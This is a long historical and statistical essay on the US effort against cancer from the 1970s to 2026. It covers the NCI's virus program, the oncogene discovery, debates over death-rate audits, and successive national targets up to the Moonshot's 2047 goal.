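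More money would not have solved the problem quickly. Testing a chemical in animals took several years, no matter how many the NCI tested at once. Faster tests on cells in a dish looked promising but still needed development. Umberto Saffiotti, who had led this program since 1968, resigned in 1976, complaining of too few staff and too much bureaucracy. His superiors blamed him for developing the faster tests too slowly.

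### The search for a human cancer virus

The Virus Cancer Program was the NCI's most ambitious attempt to direct research toward a chosen result. It began in the 1960s as a search for viruses that cause leukemia, and its goal was to develop a vaccine.

The polio vaccines of the 1950s were the model for the search for cancer viruses. Scientists had identified the poliovirus, learned to grow it in large quantities, and then killed or weakened it so that it would produce immunity without causing disease. They did this without knowing in molecular detail how the virus destroys nerve cells. If viruses also caused the common human cancers, a vaccine might prevent them before anyone understood how a cell turns cancerous. The idea was very attractive because it seemed to offer a way around the gaps in basic knowledge that critics had pointed to in 1971.

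The search for cancer viruses also suited central management. Most university scientists work on grants. They propose a project, and other scientists judge it against competing proposals. The Virus Cancer Program relied mainly on contracts, under which the institute decides what work it wants and pays a laboratory or company to do it. Contracts make sense for jobs such as breeding animals or producing a virus in bulk, but they work less well when nobody knows which experiment will matter.

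The comparison with polio had weak points from the start. Unlike polio, the common cancers do not spread from person to person in outbreaks. Some tumor viruses also copy their genes into the DNA of the cells they infect, and animals can inherit such genes from their parents. In 1969 Robert Huebner and George Todaro, two NCI virologists, proposed that all vertebrates carry cancer-causing viral genes left over from ancient infections, and that chemicals or radiation can switch them on. If they were right, an ordinary vaccine could not prevent the infection, because it had happened in a remote ancestor.

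Even finding a human virus was difficult. In 1972 researchers reported a promising candidate from a child's muscle tumor. They had grown the tumor cells in unborn kittens, and the cells had begun to release a virus. It turned out to be one that cats carry in their own DNA. More money could pay for more searches, but those searches could also produce more false leads until scientists had better ways to trace a virus to its source.

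The advisory board set up a review in March 1973, under Norman Zinder of Rockefeller University, because outside scientists had complained. A year later, his committee accepted that research on viruses and human cancer was worth doing but objected to the goal of a vaccine. It argued that scientists knew too little about how cancer arises to justify the comparison with polio.

The committee was just as critical of the contracts. Officials who ran parts of the program dominated the review of proposals, and people who held contracts or hoped to get them also took part. Some contracts simply extended the research of the program's own scientists. Most virologists outside the program had no real way to compete for the money. The committee members were "quite sure" that the same sum, awarded by open competition to many more laboratories, would have accomplished much more.

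That last claim can't be tested, and outside virologists stood to gain if the NCI accepted it. But the complaint about conflicts of interest doesn't depend on it. When the people who choose projects also benefit from them, a larger budget can buy more of the same work without anyone noticing that the work is poor. This is one way returns to effort can fall during a funding surge.

The NCI's advisory board appointed a group under Harold Amos of Harvard Medical School to oversee the program, which also set up its own committee of outside advisers and made its reviews stricter. In June 1975 Amos's group broadly approved the changes. The institute also tightened the review of its other research contracts. Across the NCI, the split between grants and contracts had already moved from 50–50 to 55–45 between 1972 and 1974, which Rauscher cited as a sign that he was listening to scientists.

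### A cancer gene in healthy birds

The most important result of tumor virus research came in 1976, and it made a vaccine look less promising. It concerned the Rous sarcoma virus, which Peyton Rous had found in a chicken tumor more than sixty years earlier. The virus can turn healthy cells cancerous within days. Peter Vogt, a virologist in Los Angeles, had isolated mutants that still infected cells and multiplied but no longer caused this kind of tumor, because they had lost part of their genetic material. The missing part therefore contained the gene that caused the cancer. Scientists call such a gene an *oncogene*, and they named this one *src*.

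Dominique Stehelin, a French researcher in the San Francisco laboratory of Michael Bishop and Harold Varmus, wanted to know where the gene had come from. He used reverse transcriptase, the viral enzyme that Temin and Baltimore had discovered in 1970, to make radioactive DNA copies of the normal virus's genes. Then he mixed the copies with genetic material from a mutant virus that lacked the cancer gene. Copies of the genes that the two viruses shared stuck to the mutant's material, and he removed them. The remaining copies matched only the cancer gene. They would stick to that gene wherever it occurred, and their radioactivity would reveal it.

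Stehelin tested the DNA of healthy birds and found the gene in uninfected chickens, as well as in quail, turkeys and ducks. The match was very close in chickens and looser in birds less closely related to them. This pattern is typical of an ordinary gene that species inherit from a common ancestor and that slowly changes in each of them. It should not have appeared if a virus had recently carried the gene into the chicken. Stehelin, Varmus, Bishop and Vogt concluded that the virus had picked up the gene from a bird. By 1978 Bishop and Varmus's laboratory had found related DNA in mammals, including humans.

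This meant Huebner and Todaro were right that healthy cells contain genes that can cause cancer, but a virus had not put them there. They were normal cell genes that a virus could make dangerous. A chemical, radiation or a copying error might do the same by damaging the gene in place. In 1982 several laboratories showed that in a human bladder cancer, a change to a single letter of DNA had turned a normal gene into an oncogene. Bishop and Varmus received the Nobel Prize in 1989, and work on oncogenes later led to new drugs.

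Stehelin could not have done this experiment in 1970, because he first needed reverse transcriptase to make his probe and Vogt's mutants to isolate the right part of it. Both came out of research on how tumor viruses work. The NCI's spending on viruses helped that field grow, so the program deserves some credit for the discovery. But the discovery also removed the main reason for thinking that one vaccine could prevent most cancers.

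Viruses do cause some human cancers. Hepatitis B virus can cause liver cancer, and papillomaviruses cause most cervical cancers. Vaccines now exist against both, so the hope of 1971 had some basis. But the program had mostly searched among retroviruses, which use reverse transcriptase. In 1980 Robert Gallo's laboratory at the NCI reported the first retrovirus known to infect people, which causes a rare leukemia.

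Researchers soon put the tools from this search to an unexpected use, finding the virus that causes AIDS. In 1976 Gallo's laboratory had described a growth factor that keeps T cells, a type of human immune cell, alive in culture. AIDS, which doctors first described in 1981, destroys these cells. In 1983 Françoise Barré-Sinoussi, Luc Montagnier and their colleagues in Paris grew T cells from a patient and detected reverse transcriptase in the culture, which led them to discover the retrovirus now called HIV. AZT, the first drug approved against HIV, blocks the same enzyme. Chemists had made it in the 1960s as a possible cancer drug.

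### Schmidt's report of 1977

The bicentennial passed without a cure, and by then people were arguing about whether patients were doing better at all. In 1975 the journalist Daniel Greenberg used the NCI's own data to argue that survival rates had hardly improved since the 1950s. The institute accepted his figures but replied that they gave an incomplete picture.

In his fifth yearly report to the president, which Rettig quotes, Schmidt wrote that basic research had greatly extended scientific knowledge and that this "only underlines how vast are the areas of ignorance which remain." He thought treatment had improved, especially through combinations of surgery, radiation and drugs for the more common tumors, but without a spectacular breakthrough. He now accepted that directed research had limits and gave the national plan almost no importance. He wrote that "we are, in truth, profoundly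 ignorant about the real nature of cancer," and that eliminating it as a major disease would therefore require a far deeper understanding of it.

His opponents had made much the same argument in 1971. Rettig leaves open whether the crusaders had deceived the public then or had not known how hard the problem was. Schmidt's words fit the second explanation better, though he was also defending a budget of more than $800 million and so had reason to ask for patience. He remained certain that biologists could solve cancer, but he no longer thought that anyone could say "when or at what cost."

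## The target for 2000 and the first audits, 1984 to 1997

In January 1984, seven years after Schmidt wrote that nobody could say when biologists would solve cancer, the NCI set itself a new deadline, committing to halve the cancer death rate by 2000. *NCI Committed To 50 Percent Mortality Reduction By 2000* (1984) reported the commitment in The Cancer Letter, a newsletter on cancer policy. Unlike the earlier talk of a cure, the target specified a measure, an amount and a date, so outsiders could check it.

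### How the NCI arrived at half

The NCI's director, Vincent DeVita, explained the figures to the advisory board that spring. According to The Cancer Letter's *NCI Details How Year 2000 Goal Can Be Reached*, the age-adjusted death rate in 1980 was 168 per 100,000 people, and the goal was 84. If the rate stayed the same, the NCI expected 575,000 Americans to die of cancer in 2000, so halving the rate would save about 288,000 lives that year. Of the 50% reduction, 30 percentage points would come from better treatment, 15 from less smoking, and 5 from better diets.

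The estimate for treatment is surprisingly high, given that it counted only existing methods. The NCI thought it could save 173,000 lives a year by getting the best current care to more patients. The Panel of Consultants had made the same kind of claim in 1970, before it became clear that specialists disagreed about which care was best.

DeVita also put the cost at nearly $1.5 billion for fiscal 1986, rising to more than $2 billion in 1990. The budget did not grow that fast. Peter Greenwald, who ran the NCI's prevention division, called for "a second big push" to follow the one that began in 1971. The Cancer Letter blamed the old predictions of a cure by 1976 on "a few overenthusiastic supporters," although both chambers of Congress had adopted that date unanimously in 1970.

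In 1985 the advisory board approved a fuller plan, which The Cancer Letter's *NCAB Approves Year 2000 Report* excerpted. The goal was now to halve the rate that the NCI projected for 2000. Since the projection allowed for rising lung cancer, this was probably an easier target than half the 1980 rate. In 1986, the Association of Community Cancer Centers' *The Next Fifteen Years* still gave the goal as half the 1980 rate. By then the NCI expected only half of the reduction to come from treatment, and the rest from prevention and screening.

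The planners left possible breakthroughs out of their calculation. They relied instead on large changes in what ordinary people and their doctors did.

| | When the NCI wrote the plan | Target for 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who smoke | 33.8% | 15% or less |
| 20-year-olds who smoke | 36% | under 15% |
| Women aged 40 to 70 who have a yearly mammogram | 15% | 80% |
| Women aged 40 to 70 who have a Pap smear every three years | 57% | 85% |
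| Fat eaten per person per day | 160 grams | 100 grams |
| People who are obese | 20% | 5% |

They also assumed that survival would improve by 1.5 percent a year, compounded. Over fifteen years this would raise five-year relative survival from 49 percent to about 61 percent, and cut the share of patients who died of their cancer within five years by about a quarter. Survival had risen faster than that between the early 1960s and the mid-1970s, from 38 to 48 percent. But it was only about one percentage point higher for patients diagnosed from 1976 to 1981, so progress had already slowed to below the pace the planners assumed.

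Greenwald later complained in The Cancer Letter that people had focused on the predicted death rate and ignored the effort society would have to make to reach it. His complaint is fair, because the NCI's forecast was conditional. But the NCI had presented the result as a goal it could reach, even though it could not make anyone stop smoking. The death rate was still rising, and halving the 1980 rate between 1984 and 2000 would have required a fall of more than 4 percent a year.

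### Bailar and Smith's audit

In May 1986 the *New England Journal of Medicine* published *Progress Against Cancer?*, an assessment of the whole effort by two biostatisticians, John Bailar of Harvard and Elaine Smith of the University of Iowa. They used death certificates from the entire country for 1950 to 1982. For new cases and survival, they used the NCI's cancer registries, which had covered about a tenth of the population since 1973. They limited the registry figures to white patients because the numbers for other groups were too small.

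| Measure | Start | End | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer deaths, 1962 to 1982 | 278,562 | 433,795 | +56% |
| Deaths per 100,000, not adjusted for age | 151.0 | 188.8 | +25% |
| Age-adjusted death rate, 1962 to 1982 | 170.2 | 185.1 | +8.7% |
| Age-adjusted incidence, 1973 to 1981 | 368.2 | 399.4 | +8.5% |
| Five-year relative survival, diagnoses of 1973 and 1978 | 46.8% | 49.2% | +5.1% |

The adjusted rates use the American population of 1980 as the standard. They wrote that anyone could pick from such figures to give any impression from "overwhelming success against cancer to disaster." To prevent this, they proposed one main measure, the age-adjusted death rate for all cancers combined. Nobody can improve it by leaving out cancers with poor results, and it depends much less on what doctors decide to call cancer than incidence or survival does.

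They gave several examples of that last problem. In 1974 the public learned that the wives of the president and the vice president had breast cancer, and many women went for screening. Reported incidence jumped for a year, but deaths did not change afterward. They concluded that doctors had counted some harmless growths as cancers. Studies of prostate tissue from old men often found microscopic tumors in about a quarter of them, far more than ever became ill. In trials of lung cancer screening, the screened group had more cancers, earlier cancers and much better survival than the unscreened group, but nearly the same death rate.

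These examples also cast doubt on the NCI's plan for 2000, which counted on rising survival to reduce deaths. If part of the rise came from earlier diagnosis or the detection of harmless tumors, deaths would fall by less than the planners had calculated. The NCI could hardly object to the death rate as a measure, because it had used the same measure for its target. But as Bailar and Smith noted, it still used survival to describe its past progress.

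In 1986, John Bailar and Elaine Smith concluded that 35 years of work, mostly on treatment, "must be judged a qualified failure." There had been real gains, but they were small. Deaths had fallen notably among people under 30, for example, but that group accounted for only 1 to 2 percent of cancer deaths. Bailar and Smith thought the target for 2000 was unrealistic and wanted more research on prevention.

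The pattern extended beyond the United States. In a letter to the journal, Jan Stjernswärd and colleagues at the World Health Organization reported that in 28 developed countries, the age-adjusted cancer death rate rose by 19 percent in men and fell by 2 percent in women between 1960 and 1980. Lung cancer rose steeply in both.

### The second audit

Eleven years later, Bailar repeated his analysis with Heather Gornik. In *Cancer Undefeated*, Bailar and Gornik (1997) found that the cancer death rate rose 6 percent, from 189.6 per 100,000 in 1970 to 200.9 in 1994. It had peaked at 203.0 in 1991 and then fallen by 1 percent. They saw "little reason" to change the verdict of 1986 and called hopes of a large reduction by 2000 "clearly misplaced." They were right about the target, since the rate fell by less than 1 percent a year through the 1990s, according to *Treating Cancer as a Public Health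 Problem* in Issues in Science and Technology.

The figures in the two papers cannot be compared directly, because the second paper used the 1990 population as its standard. That population was older than the first paper's standard, so the same risks produce a higher rate.

| Year | Standard population of 1980 | Standard population of 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 170.2 | |
| 1970 | | 189.6 |
| 1982 | 185.1 | about 195.6 |
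| 1991 | | 203.0 |
| 1994 | | 200.9 |

On the same standard, the rate rose by only 2.7 percent from 1982 to 1994, according to Bailar and Gornik, and the table's figure of 195.6 for 1982 is calculated from that increase. Comparing 185.1 for 1982 with 200.9 for 1994 gives a misleading rise of 8.5 percent because the two figures use different standards. The NCI's figure of 168 for 1980 is lower still, almost certainly because the institute used the younger population of 1970 as its standard.

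The standard can also change the trend. Using its 1970 standard, the NCI reported a fall of 2.6 percent from 1991 to 1995, according to The Cancer Letter's *Critic Bailar Declares The Defeat Of Cancer Treatment* (1997). Part of the difference from Bailar's 1 percent comes from the extra year. The rest is because death rates were falling faster among the young, and the younger 1970 population gives them more weight. The NCI said there is no scientific rule for choosing a standard. Bailar and Gornik preferred one from within the years they were studying, which makes sense if the aim is to describe the people who were at risk.

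From 1970 to 1994, the cancer death rate fell by about 25 percent among people under 55 and rose by 15 to 20 percent among older people. The overall rate went up because cancer is much more common in old age. The letters of 1986 included an example from 1950 to 1980, when the death rate at ages 30 to 34 fell by 31 percent, from 25.1 to 17.3 per 100,000. At ages 65 to 69 it rose by only 21 percent, from 597.6 to 722.7. That is 8 fewer deaths per 100,000 people in the younger group and 125 more in the older one.

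### Results still on the way

Both papers angered people in cancer research. Greenwald had done 15 broadcast interviews to answer the first one by the afternoon after it appeared, according to The Cancer Letter's *DCPC Board Approves New CCOP RFA* (1986). He mainly argued that the death rate reflects medical care from years earlier. DeVita and David Korn of Stanford made the same point in a letter to the journal. They wrote that the extra money had begun only in 1972, and that for many cancers the deaths of 1982 reflected diagnosis and treatment between 1972 and 1975.

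Breast cancer was their best example. Of the women who died of it in 1982, 18 percent had been diagnosed before 1972. Chemotherapy after surgery first showed good results in 1976, but many doctors did not adopt it until the 1980s. James Holland, a pioneer of cancer chemotherapy, said that many cures already existed that "just haven't come out of the computer yet."

Bailar and Smith replied that most people who die of cancer do so within two or three years of diagnosis. Breast cancer, the main exception, caused only 9 percent of cancer deaths. Any major improvement in survival by 1981 should therefore have been visible in the 1983 deaths, but none was.

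The next decade mostly supported them. The treatments of the late 1970s had had ample time to affect the cancer death rate, yet it was higher in 1994 than in 1982. Holland was partly right about breast cancer. The breast cancer death rate among women under 55 fell by almost 25 percent after 1970, and the decline began before mammography was common. Better treatment probably helped, because a review of 28 trials had found that chemotherapy cut the yearly odds of death by about 22 percent in women under 50. Chemotherapy did little for older women, whose death rate rose by about 10 percent. The hormone-blocking drug tamoxifen helped older women in the trials, but by 1994 their death rate had only leveled off.

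DeVita's argument also counted against his own target. If a treatment needs ten years or more to affect the death rate, only treatments already in wide use by about 1990 could help halve it by 2000. The Cancer Letter had warned in 1985 that, to meet the target, the expanded trials, cancer centers and public education would have to be running at full strength by 1990.

### Lung cancer and the single total

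Some of Bailar's colleagues thought he should leave out lung cancer because its rising death rate dominated the total. The age-adjusted death rate for all cancers rose by 8 percent after 1950, but without lung cancer it fell by 13 percent.

Bailar and Smith answered that this was selective. Stomach cancer had declined for reasons largely unrelated to treatment, and cervical cancer mainly because of screening and other changes outside treatment. When they removed those two cancers as well, the rate fell only from 130.1 in 1950 to 128.9 in 1980. Holland objected that they should then also remove the other cancers that smoking causes, such as those of the mouth, throat and bladder. The objection was fair, and it shows how hard it is to measure the effect of treatment by removing cancers from the total.

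However, lung cancer has to be included when judging the NCI's target. The NCI had expected nearly a third of the planned reduction to come from less smoking, so it could not leave out smoking-related deaths when the rate went up. Other cancers also showed little improvement in the years after the Act. Their combined death rate fell by only 0.1 percent a year between 1975 and 1986, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘War on Cancer’ Strategy Challenged by Critics*.

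A broader complaint was that no single number can describe a hundred diseases. Greenwald said in the Los Angeles Times' *Accuracy of Critical Report Questioned* that the evidence as a whole pointed to "cautious success." At the Senate's request, the NCI set up a committee on how to measure progress. In 1990 the committee recommended looking at deaths, incidence and survival, at early signs such as falling tobacco use, and at new knowledge that might help later. R. P. Wise of the Food and Drug Administration suggested counting the years of life lost before age 65. By that measure, the toll fell by 4.1 percent between 1979 and 1984. Bailar and Smith rejected this measure because it gives no weight to deaths after 65.

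Later data partly support the complaint, because they show that a nearly flat total can hide large changes in opposite directions. Deaths from the main childhood cancers fell by about half from the 1970s to the 1990s because treatment improved, while the lung cancer death rate among women aged 55 and over nearly quadrupled. But children under 15 accounted for only 1,699 of the 529,904 cancer deaths in 1993. The total was still the right test of the promise, which was about the total, even though it is a poor measure of what research had achieved against any one disease.

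Another argument was that fewer people were dying of heart disease and stroke, so more lived long enough to die of cancer. This raises the number of cancer deaths but has less effect on the age-adjusted rate, because people who survive a heart attack are also counted in the population at risk. The rate rises only if these survivors are more prone to cancer than other people their age. That is plausible, since smoking causes both heart disease and cancer, but neither side measured it.

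### Doll's reading by age

Richard Doll, a British epidemiologist who had helped establish that smoking causes lung cancer, offered the most careful challenge. Doll (1989), in *Progress Against Cancer*, agreed that the death rate was the right measure but thought combining all ages was a serious mistake. A man of 70 may die of lung cancer in 1985 because of cigarettes he smoked in 1940, whereas in a man of 35 both the causes and the treatment must be fairly recent. Doll therefore looked at the young to see what had changed lately and to predict what would happen to the old.

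He worked mainly with British and Swedish figures from the early 1950s to the early 1980s. Among people under 20, cancer death rates had fallen by 37 to 55 percent in four countries, including the United States, almost entirely because of better treatment. For adults aged 20 to 44 in England and Wales, he examined 49 categories of cancer, counting men and women separately. Death rates had fallen by more than 10 percent in 28 and risen by more than 10 percent in 13. He concluded that "we are clearly winning the war."

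This is a good answer to the claim that the war was being lost, but it is less effective against the claim that treatment had disappointed. Doll credited new treatments for much of the fall in deaths from Hodgkin's disease and for the fall in deaths from testicular cancer. But he thought stomach cancer deaths had declined almost entirely because fewer people were getting the disease, perhaps because refrigerators had replaced salt as a way to preserve food. Lung cancer deaths among young men had fallen by 55 percent, which he attributed mainly to less smoking and to cigarettes with less tar.

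His method also predicted that the gains among the young would spread to the old as those generations aged. The figures through 1994 fit this prediction reasonably well. Bailar and Gornik found that death rates among older men had recently begun to fall. For men of all ages, the rate fell from 259.6 per 100,000 in 1990 to 253.2 in 1994, while the rate for women stayed about level.

Bailar had expected a decline too. In 1987 he and Smith wrote that lung cancer deaths would surely fall, and that this success of prevention would "far outweigh" every advance in treatment since 1950. So once the total rate began to fall, the two sides disagreed mostly about what had caused the decline. Bailar and Gornik attributed it to less smoking, lower incidence and earlier detection. Samuel Broder, who had led the NCI after DeVita, thought it absurd to separate detection from treatment. "You don't treat somebody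 with a diagnosis," he told The Cancer Letter. He was right that finding a tumor early saves lives only if doctors can then remove or destroy it. But they may do so with an operation that surgeons already performed in 1971, so a gain from early detection is not evidence that the new treatments worked.

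## The fall in the death rate and the later targets, 1991 to 2026

The decline that Bailar and Gornik saw in its first years continued for three decades. By 2023 the age-adjusted death rate was 34 percent below its 1991 peak, according to the American Cancer Society, having fallen by an average of about 1.3 percent a year. Five-year relative survival has reached 70 percent, up from 49 percent in the mid-1970s. Yet the society expects 626,140 Americans to die of cancer in 2026, nearly 100,000 more than in 1993, because the population is larger and older.

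Measuring the fall in the cancer death rate from its 1991 peak makes progress since the National Cancer Act of 1971 look greater than it was, because the rate rose for the first twenty years after the act. Havas, Yin and Adams (2022), in *The role of aging in cancer*, put the net fall from 1971 to 2019 at 27 percent and declined to call it "an unqualified success story."

### How to count deaths that did not happen

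The American Cancer Society also estimates that the decline has averted 4.8 million deaths. That figure depends on an assumption about how many people would have died of cancer without the decline.

Jemal and colleagues at the society set out the method in 2010. They took each age group's death rate in the peak year, which was 1990 for men and 1991 for women, and multiplied it by the number of people in that age group in each later year. This gave the deaths expected if the rates had never changed. Then they subtracted the actual deaths and added up the differences. Suppose 1,000 of every 100,000 men in their late sixties died of cancer in the peak year, and a later year has 5 million men of that age. The expected number of deaths is 50,000. If 35,000 die, the other 15,000 count as averted.

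Jemal and colleagues used this method to estimate that about 767,000 deaths had been averted by 2006. The total is now six times larger, though progress did not become six times faster, because each year adds its own gap between expected and actual deaths. With the death rate a third below its peak, that gap is roughly 320,000 deaths a year, and the total would keep growing by about that much annually even if the rate stopped falling.

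The estimate of 4.8 million averted deaths assumes that without progress the death rates would have stayed at their peak. They might have kept rising if Americans had gone on smoking as before, in which case 4.8 million is too low. Some rates would have fallen without any help from medicine, as the rate for stomach cancer did, so the total doesn't measure what medicine achieved. Averted deaths are also only postponed, and some of these people have since died of something else, or of cancer at an older age.

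Estimates of averted lung cancer deaths depend heavily on the baseline. *Temporal Trends in Lung Cancer Mortality Across 48 Countries from 1950 to 2019* uses the peak rate as its baseline and gives about 922,000 averted deaths in the United States up to 2017. The American Cancer Society (2025) put the number at more than 3.8 million between 1970 and 2022. The second estimate covers more years, but that explains only part of the difference. Lung cancer deaths were still rising in the 1970s and 1980s, so an estimate that starts in 1970 has to use as its baseline the even steeper rise that would have occurred if people had not cut down on smoking.

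### What brought the rate down

Four cancers account for most of the decline. Among men, lung cancer made up 37 percent of the reductions between 1990 and 2006, prostate cancer 24 percent and colorectal cancer 17 percent, according to Jemal and colleagues. Among women, breast cancer made up 37 percent and colorectal cancer 23 percent. Lung cancer's share of the decline among men rose to 47 percent for the longer period from 1990 to 2019, according to *Trends in US Adult Smoking Prevalence, 2011 to 2022*. Women's lung cancer death rate did not start falling until 2002, because the generation of women who smoked most was born more than a decade after the generation of men who smoked most.

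*Estimation of Cancer Deaths Averted From Prevention, Screening, and Treatment Efforts, 1975-2020* (Goddard, Feuer and colleagues, 2024) is the most ambitious attempt to explain these declines. It uses statistical models of lung, breast, colorectal, prostate and cervical cancer to estimate how many more Americans would have died without the advances in prevention, screening and treatment since 1975, and how much each kind of advance contributed.

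Goddard and colleagues estimated 5.9 million averted deaths. Science News' *Cancer screening and quitting smoking have saved nearly 6 million lives* reports that 80 percent of these were due to prevention and screening, which leaves about 1.2 million for treatment. Lung cancer accounts for 3.45 million of the total, and Goddard and colleagues attribute 98 percent of those to less smoking. Screening for lung cancer was rare, and before 2014 treatment mostly eased symptoms. Less smoking therefore explains more than half of all the averted deaths in the study. Treatment accounts for about 45 percent of the averted deaths from the other four cancers combined.

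The balance between treatment and screening varies sharply by cancer. Treatment accounts for about three quarters of the roughly one million breast cancer deaths averted, and mammograms for the rest. For colorectal cancer, screening accounts for about four fifths of some 940,000 averted deaths, in part because doctors can remove growths in the bowel before they become cancerous.

The smoking estimate is the most secure of these because the effect is very large and the cause is well established. The others depend more on the models. National death rates that Weir and colleagues compiled raise a doubt about the colorectal cancer estimate. Among white women, the death rate from this cancer fell by about a fifth between 1975 and 1990, from 25.1 to 20.2 per 100,000. But only 27 percent of Americans aged 50 or over were up to date with screening in 1987, so something besides screening was probably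 contributing to the decline too.

The effect of screening on deaths is even harder to judge for prostate cancer. Goddard and colleagues credit screening with 56 percent of the averted prostate cancer deaths. But Jemal and colleagues note that an American trial of the screening blood test found no reduction in deaths, although a European trial did. Death rates also fell substantially in countries where few men took the test.

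The breast cancer death rate has fallen since the mid-2000s even though the number of new cases per 100,000 women has risen, so prevention cannot explain the fall. But women did not benefit equally. In 1975, black women were slightly less likely than white women to die of breast cancer. According to data from Weir and colleagues, their death rate was about 40 percent higher by 2009. Black women more often have tumors that respond poorly to drugs, which explains part of the gap. The rest is probably due to later diagnosis and worse care, which more laboratory research would not have fixed.

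### Better survival with advanced cancer

The strongest evidence for better treatment comes from patients whose cancer has already spread, since few of them owe their survival to early detection. *Cancer statistics, 2026 (2026)*, the society's report for researchers, gives these changes in five-year relative survival:

| | Mid-1990s | Diagnoses of 2015–2021 |
|---|---|---|
| All cancers that had spread to distant organs | 17% | 35% |
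| Melanoma, distant spread | 16% | 35% |
| Rectal cancer, distant spread | 8% | 18% |
| Lung cancer, nearby spread | 20% | 37% |
| Lung cancer, distant spread | 2% | 10% |
| Myeloma, all patients | 32% | 62% |
| Liver cancer, all patients | 7% | 22% |

Part of this improvement may be an illusion. Modern scanners find small metastases that doctors used to miss, so some patients who would once have been in the "nearby" group are now in the "distant" group. These patients are sicker than most of the "nearby" group but healthier than most of the "distant" group, so moving them raises average survival in both groups even if nobody lives longer. This can't explain the doubling for myeloma, though, because that figure covers everyone with the disease.

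In the American Cancer Society's *ACS Annual Statistics Report* (2026), lead author Rebecca Siegel called the rise in survival a "stunning victory" and credited decades of research. The effect on total deaths has been smaller than her words suggest. Myeloma and melanoma, two of the cancers with the largest gains, will cause about 3 percent of cancer deaths in 2026. Lung cancer will cause 20 percent, and nine in ten patients whose lung cancer has spread to distant parts of the body still die within five years. Survival and deaths can also rise together, as they did with liver cancer. Its death rate among men rose by almost half between 1990 and 2006, mainly because more people had hepatitis C.

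### How much research after 1971 could explain

Most of the fall in smoking was due to knowledge that predates the Act. Scientists had linked cigarettes to lung cancer by the early 1950s, and according to Jemal and colleagues, educated people were the first to quit, in that decade. Later studies may have helped more people quit. Pap smears, which prevent cervical cancer, were also spreading in the 1950s.

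In the study by Goddard and colleagues, about 2.5 million averted deaths, or 43 percent of the total, remain after excluding the lung cancer deaths that less smoking prevented. Research begun after 1971 could account for at most that share of the averted deaths from these five cancers. The true share must be lower, since the 43 percent includes deaths averted by Pap smears and treatments that doctors already had. Treatment alone accounts for 20 percent of the total. Some of that treatment also predates the Act, but much of the work on colorectal screening came later and should be added. A share between a fifth and two fifths seems reasonable, though this is a rough calculation.

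The estimate also covers only five cancers, which will cause 42 percent of American cancer deaths in 2026. The others include leukemia, lymphoma and myeloma, where drugs have helped most, so treatment's share for all cancers could be higher. But they also include pancreatic cancer, which will kill more than 52,000 people in 2026. Nobody appears to have made a comparable estimate covering all cancers.

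Supporters of the Act would say that counting deaths only up to 2020 judges it too soon. Craig Thompson, then head of the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, argued in the center's *Mission Possible?* that the Act paid for the tools of molecular biology on which recent treatments depend. About a third of patients now receive immunotherapy, which turns the immune system against the tumor. The argument is plausible, and most of the benefit from the newest drugs would come after the period studied by Goddard and colleagues.

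Still, cancer centers tend to emphasize their best results. The same article calls metastatic melanoma "curable in more than half of all cases," while the national five-year survival rate is 35 percent. The higher figure describes what treatment can do for some patients, and patients in trials are usually healthier than average. The national figure includes many people diagnosed in 2015 who never had the best current combination of drugs, so the gap may narrow.

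### No more deaths by 2015

After missing its target for 2000, the NCI adopted a more extreme one. In 2003 its director, Andrew von Eschenbach, set the goal of ending suffering and death from cancer by 2015. He expected doctors to prevent some cancers, catch others early and control the rest, so that people who weren't cured would live with cancer instead of dying of it.

The optimism had some basis in funding, since it came at the end of the NCI's second budget surge. But even continued budget growth could hardly have made the plan succeed, because by DeVita's own reasoning about how slowly treatments affect the death rate, nearly every treatment needed for 2015 would have had to be close to ready in 2003.

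Nearly 600,000 Americans died of cancer in 2015, so the goal was missed by a wide margin. The death rate among white men and women fell by around 1.5 percent a year from 2003 to 2009, according to figures from Weir and colleagues. At that pace, the rate would fall by about a sixth in twelve years.

Around the same time, the federal health department set much smaller targets in its Healthy People 2020 program. It aimed to cut death rates between 2007 and 2020 by 10 percent for most of the cancers it covered and by 15 percent for colorectal cancer. In 2015 Weir and colleagues forecast that the country would meet these targets for every cancer on the list except melanoma. Their forecast mostly extended existing trends, and meeting the targets required little more than for those trends to continue. Such targets are likely to be met, but they give little idea of what extra effort could achieve.

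### The Moonshot of 2016 and the target for 2047

In January 2016 President Barack Obama put Vice President Joe Biden in charge of a new campaign, the Cancer Moonshot. Its stated aim was to make ten years' progress in five. Congress provided $1.8 billion over seven years, which paid for more than 240 research projects, according to *Shooting for the Moon*, a Canadian modeling study.

That comes to about $260 million a year, or roughly 4 percent of the NCI's budget at the time. Doubling the speed of research with 4 percent more money would require extraordinary returns on the added spending. Biden argued that existing funding was used poorly because researchers and hospitals kept their data to themselves. Better cooperation might well speed up research at little cost, but he had no evidence that it would double the pace.

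Thompson objected to the moonshot comparison, as critics had in 1971, on the grounds that cancer researchers still lack some of the basic science.

The death rate fell by an average of 1.5 percent a year from 2014 to 2023, with no sign that the pace of decline doubled. This is only weak evidence against the Moonshot, because a laboratory that received its first grant in 2017 could hardly have affected how many people died in 2023.

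When Biden relaunched the program as president in February 2022, he gave it a measurable goal. *Shifting the Cancer Screening Paradigm*, a review of screening research, describes it as a cut of at least 50 percent in cancer mortality over 25 years, or by 2047. The death rate would have to fall by 2.7 percent every year. If it keeps falling by 1.5 percent a year instead, it will be about 31 percent lower in 2047, and the full 50 percent cut will come around 2068. If the rate falls by 1.5 percent a year until 2026, it must then fall by 3 percent a year for the next 21 years to meet the goal on time.

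| Target for the death rate | Yearly fall it requires | Yearly fall in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Half the 1980 rate by 2000 | More than 4% | Less than 1% in the 1990s |
| No deaths by 2015 | More than any steady percentage | About 1.5% among white Americans, 2003–2009 |
| Ten years' progress in five, from 2016 | About 3%, if the death rate is the measure | 1.5%, 2014–2023 |
| Half the 2022 rate by 2047 | 2.7% | 1.5%, 2014–2023 |

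The goal for 2047 is the most modest of the four, and the country could get much of the way there by using what is already known. Smoking still causes about 30 percent of cancer deaths. If nobody smoked, most of those deaths would eventually disappear, although former smokers would stay at higher risk for decades.

Screening would prevent fewer deaths. *Shooting for the Moon* simulated full participation in screening among eligible people in Canada. Deaths fell by 22 percent for colorectal cancer, 19 percent for breast cancer, 36 percent for cervical cancer and 3 percent for lung cancer. If deaths fell by the same percentages in the United States, about 26,000 of the cancer deaths that the American Cancer Society expects there in 2026 would be prevented, or 4 percent of all cancer deaths. This estimate is rough because current screening rates differ between the two countries. But it suggests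 that ending smoking and achieving full participation in screening would together reduce cancer deaths by about a third. To cut deaths by half, better treatment and other kinds of prevention would have to eliminate about a quarter of the remaining deaths.

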